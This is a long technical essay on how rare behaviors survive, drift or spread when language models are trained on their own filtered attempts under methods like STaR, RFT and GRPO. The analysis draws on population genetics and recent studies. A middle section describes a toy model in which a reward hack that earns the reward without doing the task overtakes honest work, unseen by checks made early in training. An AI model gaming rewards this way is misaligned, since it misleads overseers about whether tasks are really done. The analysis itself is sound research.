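Haldane's approximation, 2s, fails for the last two rows, where it gives 100% and 200%. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* describes simulations that introduced a single mutation 200,000 times at each strength of selection. The fraction of mutations that survived was close to 2s when s was small and fell below 2s as s grew.

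The last column is a reasonable guide to establishment, the point at which bad luck is unlikely to remove a behavior. Establishment takes about 16 copies at w = 1.1 and two at w = 2. It depends on the number of copies rather than their share of the training set. A share of one in a thousand is eight copies in a training set of 8,000 attempts but less than one in a set of 600.

These copies are counted in the training data, after filtering. Suppose a round makes 8,000 attempts, and attempts with the behavior pass the filter 44% of the time while the rest pass 40%, so w is 1.1. The eight or so attempts with the behavior become about 3.5 kept examples, and the chance of survival is 46%, rather than the 79% it would be with eight kept examples. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general form of the approximation, 2s divided by the variance in the number of copies that each copy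 leaves. An attempt that hasn't yet been filtered often leaves nothing, which raises this variance from about 1.1 to 2.6 in the example and lowers the survival chance of a single attempt to less than 8%.

When selection is weak, chance also matters for many rounds. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, gives an upper limit on how long it takes for the risk of extinction to become negligible. At w = 1.1, it takes at most 23 rounds for the chance of having survived so far to come within a tenth of the chance of surviving forever. At w = 2, it takes one round. Three rounds are therefore too few to settle whether a weakly favored behavior survives. At w = 1.1, 44% of single copies still have descendants after three rounds, but more than half of those lines will eventually die out.

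The lines that survive tend to be the ones that were lucky early on. The average number of copies grows by a factor of w per round, in line with the odds rule, but that average includes the lines that have died out. At w = 1.1, a surviving line ends up about 5.7 times as large as the average, equivalent to 18 extra rounds of growth. Someone who notices a habit only after it has spread, and estimates w from how much it has spread, will therefore tend to overestimate w. A habit with no advantage can also spread by luck. Fisher calculated that a mutation with no advantage has a 2% chance of lasting 100 generations, and that those that last have about 50 copies on average.

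### Missing from the data but not from the model

Extinction is permanent in a branching process, as it is in Riis's simplest model, where a word missing from the latest text never returns.

Neural networks don't copy their training data exactly. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, repeatedly trained small networks on their own unfiltered output and compared the results with exact copying. Two networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items missing from their training data, and they lost variety more slowly than exact copying would. A network that generated images of handwritten digits instead concentrated on its most common outputs, and went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen rounds.

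A language model likely still assigns some probability to a behavior that drops out of one round's training data, so the behavior can reappear. But it may have become too rare to show up in most batches. If its share of attempts falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a batch of 8,000 attempts has only an 8% chance of containing an example.

A partial refit makes this kind of loss less likely. In Riis's model, each round may replace only a fraction α of the text. A word missing from the new batch keeps 1 − α of its share, and the sampling variance is multiplied by α². Selection also slows, but only in proportion to α. Moving halfway to the kept attempts in each round therefore gives a rare behavior about the same chance of survival as a full refit on twice as many attempts, although the behavior takes longer to spread.

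Adding examples from the original model can bring a lost behavior back. Gilestro compares such outside data to immigration and shows that its effect depends on the number of examples added per round and hardly at all on their share of the training set. Ten real samples per round maintain 95% of the variety in the real data, whether the model's own samples number in the hundreds or the millions. Preserving a particular rare behavior takes more samples. If the behavior appears in one in a thousand of the original model's samples, adding 1,000 of them per round brings in at least one instance only 63% of the time, and a single copy can still die out.

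By contrast, reference data slows a favored behavior more when it makes up a larger share of the training set. With 1,000 reference examples, w must exceed 2 for the behavior to grow in a training set of 2,000, but only about 1.05 in one of 20,000. A large training set can therefore include enough reference data to restore rare behaviors without slowing their growth much.

### Drift among equally good methods

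Chance also changes the shares of behaviors that pass the filter equally often. The standard model of this is Wright–Fisher, in which each generation is a random sample of fixed size from the previous one. Both Riis and Gilestro show that refitting a model exactly to a finite sample of its own output is the same process. A behavior's share stays the same on average, but in any one run it changes randomly, and once it reaches 0% or 100% it stays there.

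A useful measure of variety is the probability that two random attempts at a problem use different methods. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove that the expected variety after t rounds is the starting variety multiplied by

(1 − 1/N)^t

where N is the number of samples the model trains on each round. If the filter passes equally good methods at the same rate, N is the number of kept attempts. With N = 4, half of the variety disappears in about 2.4 rounds. With N = 1,000 this takes 693 rounds.

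Seddik and colleagues also bound the average time for one method to take over completely. For two equally common methods, it is between four and seven rounds when N = 4 and at least 1,000 rounds when N = 1,000. They prove that each method's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so a method that starts at one in a thousand and has no advantage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over. The previous section's result, that equally good methods keep their original proportions to each other under repeated selection, therefore holds within a single run only if the sample is infinitely large. In a finite sample, the methods keep those proportions only on average over many runs, and each run eventually ends with a single method.

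How much drift matters over a few rounds depends on whether N counts the kept attempts for one problem or for all of them. Suppose a loop keeps four attempts at each of 2,000 problems, for a total of 8,000, and the model initially uses two equally good methods equally often. If it learned each problem separately, most problems would be down to one method after about six rounds. But each method would be the one left on about half of those problems, so its overall share would stay within a few percentage points of 50%, and anyone who looked only at that figure would miss the loss of variety. If the model instead learned one general preference from all 8,000 attempts, both methods would remain available on every problem for thousands of rounds.

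Real models fall in between, because training on one problem also affects others. Seddik and colleagues note that a text model trained on many different contexts has few samples for each, so variety within a single context should disappear quickly. The number of attempts kept per problem therefore has a large effect. ReST-EM's limit of ten corresponds to a half-life of 6.6 rounds for variety within a problem. STaR kept at most one attempt per problem, so with an exact refit for each problem, all of that variety would vanish in the first round.

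In small samples, chance can also outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose two methods start out equally common on one problem, and one passes the filter 10% more often than the other. If the loop keeps four attempts per round and trains only on those, the better method takes over 59% of the time. If it keeps 1,000, the better method takes over almost every time.

Policy-gradient methods also drift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO's updates as selection plus random fluctuations. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so they are a quarter as large in groups of 64 attempts as in groups of four. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find that GRPO, in theory, doesn't favor any one correct solution over another. But nothing keeps the solutions' proportions stable, so sampling noise shifts them until one or a few dominate.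 *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that simplified versions of GRPO and REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, each end up with a single correct answer if there is no penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Groups that miss rare correct answers

GRPO changes a model only through groups that mix correct and incorrect attempts. Such a group can still lack a particular rare solution, and the update then strengthens the correct attempts that did turn up. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens. If μ is the chance that an attempt is correct and τ is the chance that it shows the rare correct solution, then a group of N attempts is mixed but lacks the rare solution with probability

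(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare solution doesn't appear in a group. The other two subtract the part of that chance that comes from groups where the attempts are all correct or all wrong.

The probability that a group has an effect without containing the rare solution is highest for groups of intermediate size. Very small groups often have no effect, and very large ones usually contain the rare solution. With μ = 0.4 and τ = 0.001, the probability is 48% for groups of two and 97% for groups of eight or 32. In larger groups, it stays above one half until about 700 attempts per group. Nearly all the group sizes that developers use are therefore in the unfavorable range for a one-in-a-thousand solution.

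A solution that is absent from such a group tends to become less probable. Plyusov and colleagues show that this can happen even while the total probability of being correct rises, partly because the sampled solutions gain probability and all probabilities must sum to 1. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that correct solutions which start out more probable are more likely to gain from training.

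Plyusov and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B with five different group sizes. They then measured its performance on mathematics and how much training had reduced its probability of producing a fixed set of correct solutions that the original model rarely produced.

| Attempts per group | pass@1 | pass@256 | Fall in log-probability of rare correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
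| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

The rare solutions lost the most at eight attempts per group, and pass@256 was also lowest there. This roughly fits the formula, though the formula doesn't predict which group size should give the lowest pass@256. When Plyusov and colleagues kept groups of eight but gave less weight to groups with many correct attempts, pass@256 rose from 64.1% to 70.3%.

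They also trained models to solve mazes in which only one sequence of moves counted as correct, and pass@k still fell during training in some runs. Since no maze had a second solution, the decline must have come from mazes that the model stopped solving at all. A fall in pass@k therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has lost alternative methods.

### Counting successes before training

The most direct evidence on how many successes a rare behavior needs comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They built a text game in which they could set how rare the right action was. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both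 cases. After two failures, there is a 57% chance that the lock has changed, so the hammer is more likely to work than the key.

They trained small language models from scratch, most with 10.7 million parameters, on nine million games by scripted players. They changed the mix of players to vary how often the training games showed a switch to the hammer after two failures. This frequency ranged from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO on 102,400 attempts per run, in groups of 4, 16 or 64, and tested them on nine rules like the one for the chest.

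Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine rules, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and 19 fell in between. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues count a run as taking off if it learns more than half of the rules. When the switch appeared once in 23 decisions in the training games, 21 of 30 runs took off, but none of 90 did when it appeared once in 232 decisions or less often. Training reduced the rare switch's remaining probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

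Near the boundary, runs with the same settings could either take off or fail to. The number of successful groups predicted the outcome. A group is successful if at least one of its attempts switches to the hammer and wins. The chance of this has the same form as pass@k, and summing it over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers calculated from the base model before training. One run in ten took off with about 10 expected successful groups, half with about 35, and nine in ten with about 80.

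The curve they fitted to 400 runs is approximately

chance of take-off = 1 − e^(−(D/45)^1.5)

where D is the expected number of successful groups. It is steeper than a branching process would suggest. If each success had its own independent chance of starting a lasting change, a curve with even odds at 35 would give 18% at 10 and about 80% at 80. The observed 10% and 90% suggest that successes reinforce one another. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues offer a likely reason, which is that all the rules share one pattern, so a success on any of them strengthens the same general habit.

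Counting groups also explained why larger groups did worse on the same number of attempts. The behavior spread in nine of ten runs with groups of 4 but in only one of ten with groups of 256, since a second winning attempt in the same group adds little. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times each instead of once, the behavior spread in all ten runs with groups of 256.

The rarest switches mostly needed more attempts to spread. A switch that occurred at one decision in 232 spread in no runs with the original number of attempts, but it spread in 15 of 20 runs with four to eight times as many, almost exactly the number predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, the researchers estimated that a 50% chance of spreading would require about 40 times the original number of attempts.

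Splitting the budget into fresh starts made takeoff less likely. With the whole budget in one run, nine of ten seeds took off. When it was split into two, four or eight separate runs from the base model, at least one run took off for seven, five and three of ten seeds, respectively. Each fresh start discarded the progress made so far. A failed run did little lasting harm. When the researchers continued training from failed runs, 21 of 30 took off, compared with nine of ten from the base model, a difference that could be due to chance.

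The threshold of 35 isn't a general constant, since the study used tiny models, an artificial game, and GRPO as the training method. It shifted even within the study; lower learning rates, for example, required two to three times as many successful groups. But across 12 changes to the training setup, the number of successful groups always predicted take-off better than the number of winning attempts or the number of problems with a winner. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, provides some support from a larger model. Yang trained an eight-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and its success rate on a problem rose only after it had sampled a correct answer to that problem.

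Expert iteration requires a somewhat different count. If a loop trains on every distinct correct attempt, as Chaudhry's did, two different successes on the same problem count twice, and dividing the same attempts into larger groups shouldn't matter. A loop that limits how many attempts it keeps per problem, or discards similar solutions, gains less from extra successes. A full refit also needs far fewer successes than GRPO did here. By the branching calculation, two kept examples are enough for a 95% chance of survival at w = 2, because the refit gives each example its full share of the next model's behavior. A GRPO update makes only a small change, and the many groups that reward the usual action can undo it.

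Before training, a developer can estimate how many examples of the behavior the first round will keep by multiplying the planned number of attempts by the behavior's share of attempts and its pass rate. If the expected number is below about 0.7, the first round will more likely than not keep no examples of it, whatever the behavior's advantage.

Starting fresh harms only loops that discard everything. STaR and ReST-EM retrain the original model in each round, but their training data still carries over most of the progress.

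## How the training update treats rare and common behaviors

A correctness filter keeps successes regardless of how rare they were, and RFT gives every kept attempt equal weight. Under the odds rule, a rare behavior multiplies as fast as a common one, but this holds only if each refit runs until the model matches the kept attempts. Training that stops earlier, or takes one small step per batch as policy-gradient methods do, moves common behaviors more than rare ones.

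### Full refits and small steps

The natural logarithm of the ratio between two behaviors' shares, log(p₁/p₂), is a convenient way to compare them. Under the odds rule, each round with a full refit adds

log w

to the log-ratio. The shares themselves don't appear. At w = 3, a behavior that starts ten times rarer has an extra factor of ten to make up, which takes log 10 / log 3, or about two more rounds.

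Small steps work differently. The simplest model of them is a softmax with one logit per behavior. A logit is an adjustable score, and each behavior's share is proportional to e raised to its logit, so the log-ratio of two behaviors is the difference between their logits. A policy-gradient step of size η changes each logit, on average, by

η × share × (pass rate − average pass rate)

The share appears in this formula because a behavior affects the update only when the model samples it. Each sampled success raises that behavior's logit by a similar amount, so a behavior that is ten times rarer gets a tenth as many increases. If there are two behaviors and the first has a pass rate higher by d, its log-odds rise by 2ηp(1 − p)d per step, which is close to 2ηpd when p is small.

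Suppose the rare behavior passes 90% of the time and the common one 30%, so w is 3 again, and take η = 0.1.

| Starting share | Full refits to a majority | Small steps to a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | about 900 |
| 0.1% | 7 | about 8,400 |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 83,000 |

Under full refits, every doubling of the odds takes equally long, but under small steps, the early doublings take much longer than the later ones. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes half of the 8,400 steps, while going from 10% to 50% takes only about 110. A behavior that is going to take over can therefore seem not to be growing for most of the training run.

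The text game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fits the small-step column better. GRPO needed a roughly fixed number of successful groups to spread a rare action in that game, so the number of attempts grew about in proportion to the action's rarity.

### Refits that stop early

Fine-tuning on filtered attempts also consists of small steps. In the softmax model, each step changes a behavior's logit by η times the gap between its share of the kept attempts and its current share. The first step of a round equals the policy-gradient step divided by the overall pass rate, so only the step size is different. A full refit differs only because it keeps taking steps toward the same target until the gap closes.

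Rare behaviors take many more steps to approach their target frequency. With the same pass rates as before, a behavior at 10% has a target of 25% after filtering, and training closes nine tenths of that gap in about 80 steps. A behavior at 0.1% has a target of 0.3%, but it has reached only 0.103% after 80 steps and needs about 5,600 to close nine tenths of the gap. If the refit ended after 80 steps, the common behavior would have made most of its gain and the rare one almost none, even though the filter favored both by the same factor.

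This bias comes from gradient steps, which move some shares a larger fraction of the way to their targets than others. Riis's model also refits only partially, but it avoids the bias because each round replaces a fixed fraction of the text, which moves every share the same fraction of the way to its target. For example, replacing half of the text at w = 3 doubles a rare behavior's share, however rare it is.

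Developers seldom consider rare behaviors when choosing the length of a refit. Chaudhry tried two, four and eight passes over the data at three learning rates, and picked the combination with the best accuracy on 100 validation problems. This method is sensible, but a habit that appears in one attempt in a thousand has almost no effect on such a score. Developers would need a separate measurement to tell whether the model shows the habit as often as it appears in the kept attempts.

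### GRPO and the lone success

GRPO seems to correct for rarity, because a success in a group that mostly failed gets a larger advantage. If s of the G attempts in a group are correct, the average reward is s/G and the standard deviation is √(s(G − s))/G. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of

√((G − s)/s)

When a group has only one success, this is √(G − 1), which is 2.6 for a group of 8, as before, and 7.9 for a group of 64.

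The correction matters most for the balance between problems. If the model solves one problem once in eight attempts and another seven times, RFT trains on seven examples of the second for every one of the first. In GRPO, the single success on the first problem gets an advantage of 2.6, and the seven successes on the second get 0.38 each, which also adds up to 2.6, so the two problems have equal influence.

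For a behavior that is rare everywhere, normalization helps less. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar averaged its effect over all the groups a model might draw. They found that, compared with plain rewards, normalization multiplies the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect attempts by at most √(G − 1), where G is the group size. The multiplier approaches this limit as the chance of success approaches zero. If a one-in-a-thousand behavior is the only way to succeed, groups of eight make it grow about 2.6 times as fast at first, but its growth remains proportional to its share. If groups were so large that nearly all of them contained a success, which would take several thousand attempts per group for this behavior, growth would instead be proportional to the square root of the share. A behavior ten times rarer would then take only about three times as long to spread.

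The normalized advantage also depends on how rare success is on a problem, not on which method the model used. When five of eight attempts are correct, all five get an advantage of 0.77, even if one uses a method the model almost never tries. A rare method therefore gets no extra advantage on a problem the model already solves in other ways.

### When two behaviors pass equally often

Suppose two methods always work and everything else fails. A full refit keeps the ratio between them the same on average, but small softmax steps shift it toward the more common method. Both methods have the same advantage, but the more common one has a larger share, so its logit rises faster.

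In July 2026 the research group Geodesic published a toy model of this effect, which it calls rich-get-richer dynamics. The model chooses among three actions, two with the same high reward and one with a lower one. When training follows the exact average update, the high-reward action that starts out more likely comes to dominate. Geodesic proved that the ratio of its probability to that of the other high-reward action rises throughout training as long as the third action is still possible, and credits an earlier proof to Barzdukas and colleagues.

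If the two good actions always pass and the third never does, each step changes the log-ratio of the good ones by

η × (p₁ − p₂) × fraction of attempts that fail

The last factor slows the process as failures become rare, because a success is then barely better than average and the update changes each behavior's probability only slightly. The table starts with one method at 2% of attempts, an equally good one at 1%, and failures at the remaining 97%. Its values follow from the softmax formula, and the pattern holds for any small step size.

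| Attempts that fail | Ratio of the methods, small steps | Ratio of the methods, full refits |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 6 | 2 |
| 10% | 16 | 2 |
| 1% | 50 | 2 |

By the time the model succeeds 90% of the time, the method that started out twice as common as the other is sixteen times as common, although both are equally good. The rarer method's share has still risen, from 1% to about 5%.

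Geodesic also simulated training on finite samples, using a policy-gradient method that resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Runs that started with the two good actions equally likely ended with very different policies, though they differed less with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Training amplified an early lead for either action. The Wright–Fisher drift described earlier also makes runs diverge, but under drift an early lead is as likely to shrink as to grow.

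The same mathematics applies to differences that don't affect the reward. In another version of the model, the two successful options are ways of thinking: aiming to do the task properly and aiming for the reward. They lead to the same success rate on the training tasks but to different actions elsewhere. Whichever is more common at the start takes over. The training curves look identical in either case, so only tests outside the training tasks show which one took over.

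### Honest work against a shortcut that always pays

Geodesic then made the rewards unequal. A model can attempt a task honestly, which works 80% of the time, or use a hack that earns the reward every time without doing the task. Training leads to the hack if the two start out equally likely, but if the hack starts out much rarer, the model first learns to do the task honestly.

This follows from the softmax formula. At the start, nearly every attempt fails, so the average reward is close to zero. The logit for hacking then rises in proportion to its share times 1, and the logit for honest work rises in proportion to its share times 0.8. Hacking therefore gains on honest work only if it is more than 80% as common. As honest work spreads, the average reward climbs toward 0.8 and the advantage of honest work over the average shrinks to zero, while a successful hack still beats the average by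 0.2. From then on hacking gains on honest work, slowly at first, and in this model it always dominates eventually.

The rarer the hack is once nearly all other attempts are honest, the more slowly it spreads. If it makes up 0.1% of attempts at that point and η = 0.1, it takes about 25,000 steps to become the majority, and after half of them it has only reached 0.2%. Honest work, starting from 10% against attempts that always fail, takes about 80 steps to become the majority. Someone who checked the model after a few thousand steps would see a good result that appeared stable. Under full refits, hacking has a w of 1.25 and would go from 0.1% to a majority in 31 rounds, which is also far more than developers usually run.

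Sampling makes the honest outcome less dependable. From some starting points, the average update led to honest work within the simulated number of steps, but individual runs sampled the hack early by chance and learned it instead. Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. The toy models have a single task and three actions, and their results depend on the softmax form.

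### Why another analysis finds that GRPO is neutral

In January 2026, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar reached conclusions that seem to contradict both the odds rule and the toy model. In their analysis, training gives each possible attempt a score. For any two attempts, the log-ratio of their probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their scores. Their theorem describes how this affects the correct attempts under three training methods.

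STaR scores each correct attempt by its share of all correct attempts, so the most common one scores highest and becomes more common until it is the only one left. GRPO gives all correct attempts the same score, so their relative probabilities change only through the neutral drift described earlier. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs to prefer one over the other. Its score for a correct attempt falls as the attempt becomes more likely, so rarer correct attempts catch up until all are equally likely.

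The STaR result conflicts with the result for a full refit, in which equally good behaviors keep their proportions, and the GRPO result conflicts with the rich-get-richer effect. Both conflicts arise because the results rest on different assumptions about the update.

| Model of the update | Change in log(p₁/p₂) for two equally good behaviors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full refit | none on average | proportions last, apart from drift |
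| Small softmax steps | proportional to p₁ − p₂ and to the failure rate | the commoner gains until failures run out |
| Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, STaR | proportional to p₁ − p₂ | the commoner takes everything |
| Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, GRPO | none on average | proportions last, apart from drift |
| Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, DPO | opposite in sign to log(p₁/p₂) | probabilities become equal |

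For GRPO, the disagreement is about how much effect one sampled success has. In a softmax with one logit per behavior, an ordinary gradient step on a success raises the behavior's logit by about the same amount whether the behavior is rare or common, so it doesn't make up for how seldom a rare behavior is sampled. The equation of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar implies that a success has a larger effect when the attempt is rare, by just enough to make up for this. The log-ratio between two methods' shares would then change in proportion to the difference in their pass rates, whatever the shares are, and GRPO would treat a rare method much as a full refit does.

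The score for STaR is defined directly, not derived from the training loss. It is close to what a small training step toward the kept attempts would give, but it omits one term. Including that term multiplies the formula by the fraction of attempts that fail, as before, so the more common attempt stops gaining once every attempt passes. If STaR trains to convergence in each round, any winner-takes-all effect comes only from drift. The theorem therefore seems to describe STaR poorly when it trains for a long time in each round, and better when it takes a few steps per round and many attempts still fail.

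The simulation doesn't settle the question. It had 12 possible attempts, eight of them correct, and ran for 5,000 steps. STaR collapsed onto one attempt almost immediately. GRPO took about 4,700 steps to collapse with batches of 16, and had not collapsed by the end with batches of 64. The simulation ran each method both with the scores from the theorem and with direct updates to the logits, and the two versions of STaR collapsed at the same time. But the version with direct updates trained on only one correct attempt per step, so luck in sampling could have caused much of its collapse.

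The effect of the update also depends on what counts as one behavior. The theorem is about individual attempts, but the same method can be worded in many ways, so its share can change for reasons unrelated to how good it is. Under their STaR score, a method that makes up 10% of attempts, spread evenly over 100 wordings, grows more slowly than one that makes up 5% and has only five wordings, because each of those five is ten times as common. Under DPO, the wordings become equally likely, so a method with more wordings ends up with a larger share.

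An entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability widely, favors rare behaviors. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis, it pulls every log-ratio toward zero in proportion to its size, so the rarest attempts get the strongest pull. It also helps rare wrong attempts. They propose adding a penalty for similarity that applies only among correct attempts. In their simulation, this kept all three groups of correct attempts in use.

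### Whether attempts at the same method rise together

Whether a real network behaves like a softmax with one logit per method depends on how training on one attempt affects others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (October 2026) measures this with a coupling between two attempts, which is the inner product of the gradients of their log-probabilities. A positive coupling means that reinforcing one attempt makes the other more likely too. After a small step, the log-probability of an attempt changes by

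η × sum over sampled attempts of (advantage × coupling)

If attempts are strongly coupled only when they share a method, a method becomes more likely mainly through its own sampled successes, as in the softmax model. If every attempt is coupled to every other, a rare method can become more likely through the successes of common ones.

The paper tested this on correct solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for competition mathematics problems. Another language model sorted the solutions by method. Couplings were much more positive between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods, where they were weak or negative. One logit per method is therefore a reasonable first approximation, at least for this model and for methods distinct enough to have names.

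The analysis then treats a strategy as a group of attempts that respond alike to training. Shares within a strategy follow the noisy replicator equation mentioned earlier. Fitness here is the average push an attempt gets from training on all the problems, not just a pass rate. Each sampled attempt is weighted in that average by how often the model produces it. Fitness therefore depends on the current shares, so this kind of replicator equation does not imply that growth is independent of rarity.

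According to the main theorem, if accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, then with high probability GRPO and two variants, DAPO and GSPO, eventually make the model use a single strategy almost every time it attempts a given problem. This should take far fewer steps than there are tokens in a typical attempt. The theorem assumes very small learning rates and long attempts. It doesn't give a definite number of steps or guarantee that the model settles on the best strategy.

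This is a stronger claim than Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's claim of neutral drift. A second theorem sets the minimum number of usable strategies needed for a given accuracy, and the paper argues that training eventually leaves fewer than this, which makes accuracy collapse. In its experiments, accuracy fell abruptly late in training for Qwen and Phi models under five training recipes, though such a fall can have other causes. One recipe included a KL penalty, and the paper proves that a penalty of fixed strength can't prevent concentration if one strategy's reward is far enough above the next highest. The proposed remedy prompts the model with several strategies per problem and keeps them in balance. It raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over the baselines, but another model supplied the prompts, so some of that gain may come from the suggested strategies themselves.

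### GRPO against filtered fine-tuning in practice

In an October 2026 study, Chaudhry compared RFT and GRPO on the counting task, using the same problems and checker for both. The main comparison used 73 training problems that the original model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. RFT reached 66.9% on the test set and GRPO 77.8%, a lead of 10.9 points. With two other training sets, where both methods also had the same number of attempts, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points.

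Three rounds of RFT scored 3.2 points higher than one, which closes part of this gap, though the repeated version also trained on more examples for more steps. The other 7.7 points reflect the remaining differences between the methods. GRPO learned from failures, compared attempts within groups, used a larger learning rate, and drew fresh samples 300 times instead of three.

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, as expected from its normalization. The original model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the one-round RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. Only 595 of the 7,961 attempts that RFT kept from the mixed training set were on hard problems. GRPO drew the same number of attempts each time it used a problem and gave rare successes more weight. The model also stopped learning from problems it had mastered, because groups whose attempts were all right or all wrong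 had no effect. On the mixed set, the fraction of such groups rose from under 30% to between 61% and 70%.

Leaving out problems with uniform results did not help RFT, although Chaudhry had predicted it would. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the full mixed set, which is about how much it varies when the same model is evaluated on different machines. The number of examples per problem still followed the original model's pass rate, so the easier problems continued to dominate the training set.

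GRPO made the model usually succeed where it had succeeded only occasionally, but did not enable it to solve more kinds of problem. On 100 test problems, pass@64 was 98.0% for the original model, 94.0% to 96.3% after one round of RFT, 96.7% after three rounds, and 95.7% to 96.7% after GRPO. These differences are within the uncertainty of such a small set. The average accuracy of single random attempts rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54% with one round of RFT, 58.5% with three rounds, and between 70% and 77% with GRPO. Some of this gain came from formatting, since a control run that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%.

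Two studies from 2025, as Chaudhry describes them, found a much smaller gap. Xiong and colleagues found that fine-tuning only on rewarded attempts was competitive with GRPO, whose main advantage came from discarding problems on which every attempt failed. Samineni and colleagues argued that, under common modeling assumptions, GRPO amounts to repeated filtered fine-tuning. A version of that fine-tuning that used both correct and incorrect attempts performed about as well as GRPO.

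The filtered methods in both studies drew new samples from the current model at every iteration, and Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000 problems available. Chaudhry sampled once from the original model, or three times in the repeated version, and trained for several passes on at most 100 problems. The softmax model predicts that fresh samples make the methods behave more alike. One small step on newly filtered attempts points, on average, in the same direction as a policy-gradient step. GRPO differs mainly in how it weights problems, moderately favoring hard ones. In large groups, it multiplies the update for a problem with a 9% pass rate by about 3.5, and for one with a 50% pass rate by 2.

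The results therefore don't show that filtered fine-tuning necessarily performs worse than GRPO. Chaudhry suggests that capping the number of attempts kept per problem, or keeping equal numbers from each difficulty level, might narrow the gap, but tested neither. The experiment measured accuracy and didn't track any particular rare behavior, so it doesn't show whether GRPO spreads one faster.

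## How a habit spreads through shared weights and rides along with success

A language model produces every attempt with the same weights, so training on a correct answer to one problem also changes what the model writes on other problems. It also reinforces parts of the answer that had nothing to do with its being correct. The odds rule doesn't account for these effects because it treats behaviors as separate types that the refit copies faithfully. A habit can spread much faster or more slowly than its effect on the pass rate would suggest.

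### What the filter selects and what training adds

Biologists have a standard way to keep these effects apart. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, divides evolutionary change into selection and transmission, where transmission covers all the ways in which offspring differ from their parents. His starting point is the Price equation, which for expert iteration becomes

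change in share = Cov(f, z) + E(f Δz)

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and f is the attempt's chance of passing divided by the average chance. The covariance Cov(f, z) is the habit's share of the kept attempts minus its share of all attempts. E(f Δz) is the change that happens in training, which equals the habit's share of the next model's attempts minus its share of the kept ones.

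Suppose 10% of attempts show a habit and pass 60% of the time, while the rest pass 40% of the time. The habit then appears in 14.3% of the kept attempts, so filtering has raised its share by 4.3 percentage points. If the retrained model shows the habit in 20% of its attempts at the same problems, training has raised that share by another 5.7 points. If it shows the habit in only 12%, training has lowered the share by 2.3 points. The short refits in the previous section are an extreme case of this drop, since they reversed almost all of a rare behavior's gain.

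The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything without some knowledge of both terms. Under simple assumptions about them, it shows that a habit can persist even though it lowers the pass rate. Suppose each refit adds the habit to a fraction μ of the attempts that would otherwise lack it, and the habit lowers an attempt's chance of passing by a fraction s. Frank derives the classic result that the habit's share of attempts settles at μ/s. With μ = 1% and s = 10%, that share is 10%.

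*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends the equation from populations to a single set of parameters, which is closer to how a network learns. In a population, selection on one trait also moves every other trait that varies with it, in proportion to their covariance. In a network, the geometry of the parameters takes the place of that covariance. A habit can therefore spread in two ways without helping on the problem at hand. In hitchhiking, the habit occurs in the same attempts as something that does help. In transfer, it depends on weights that training strengthens for other problems, so it can spread even if it never occurs in the same attempt as the behavior that helps.

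### Habits that every problem reinforces

Because of transfer, a habit that helps on many problems grows faster than one that helps on only one. Suppose one success raises the log-odds of a general habit by one small unit on the same problem and by a tenth of a unit on every other problem. After one success on each of 100 problems, the habit's log-odds have risen by 10.9 units on each. The log-odds of using a fact that matters for only one problem rise by one unit on that problem and don't change elsewhere. This transfer probably contributed to the all-or-nothing take-off in the text game described earlier, where nine rules shared one pattern.

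Yang's October 2026 study of outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only a correct final answer, gives some evidence about what spreads this way. Its main part compares 20 released models with the models they started from. All of them write long chains of reasoning, and an answer counts only if it arrives within a limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A model's pass@1 is therefore

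fraction of attempts that finish × accuracy of the finished attempts

Yang used this to split each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing more often, being right more often once finished (reliability), and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight tries (reach). Reach is net of problems that the starting model solves and the trained model always gets wrong.

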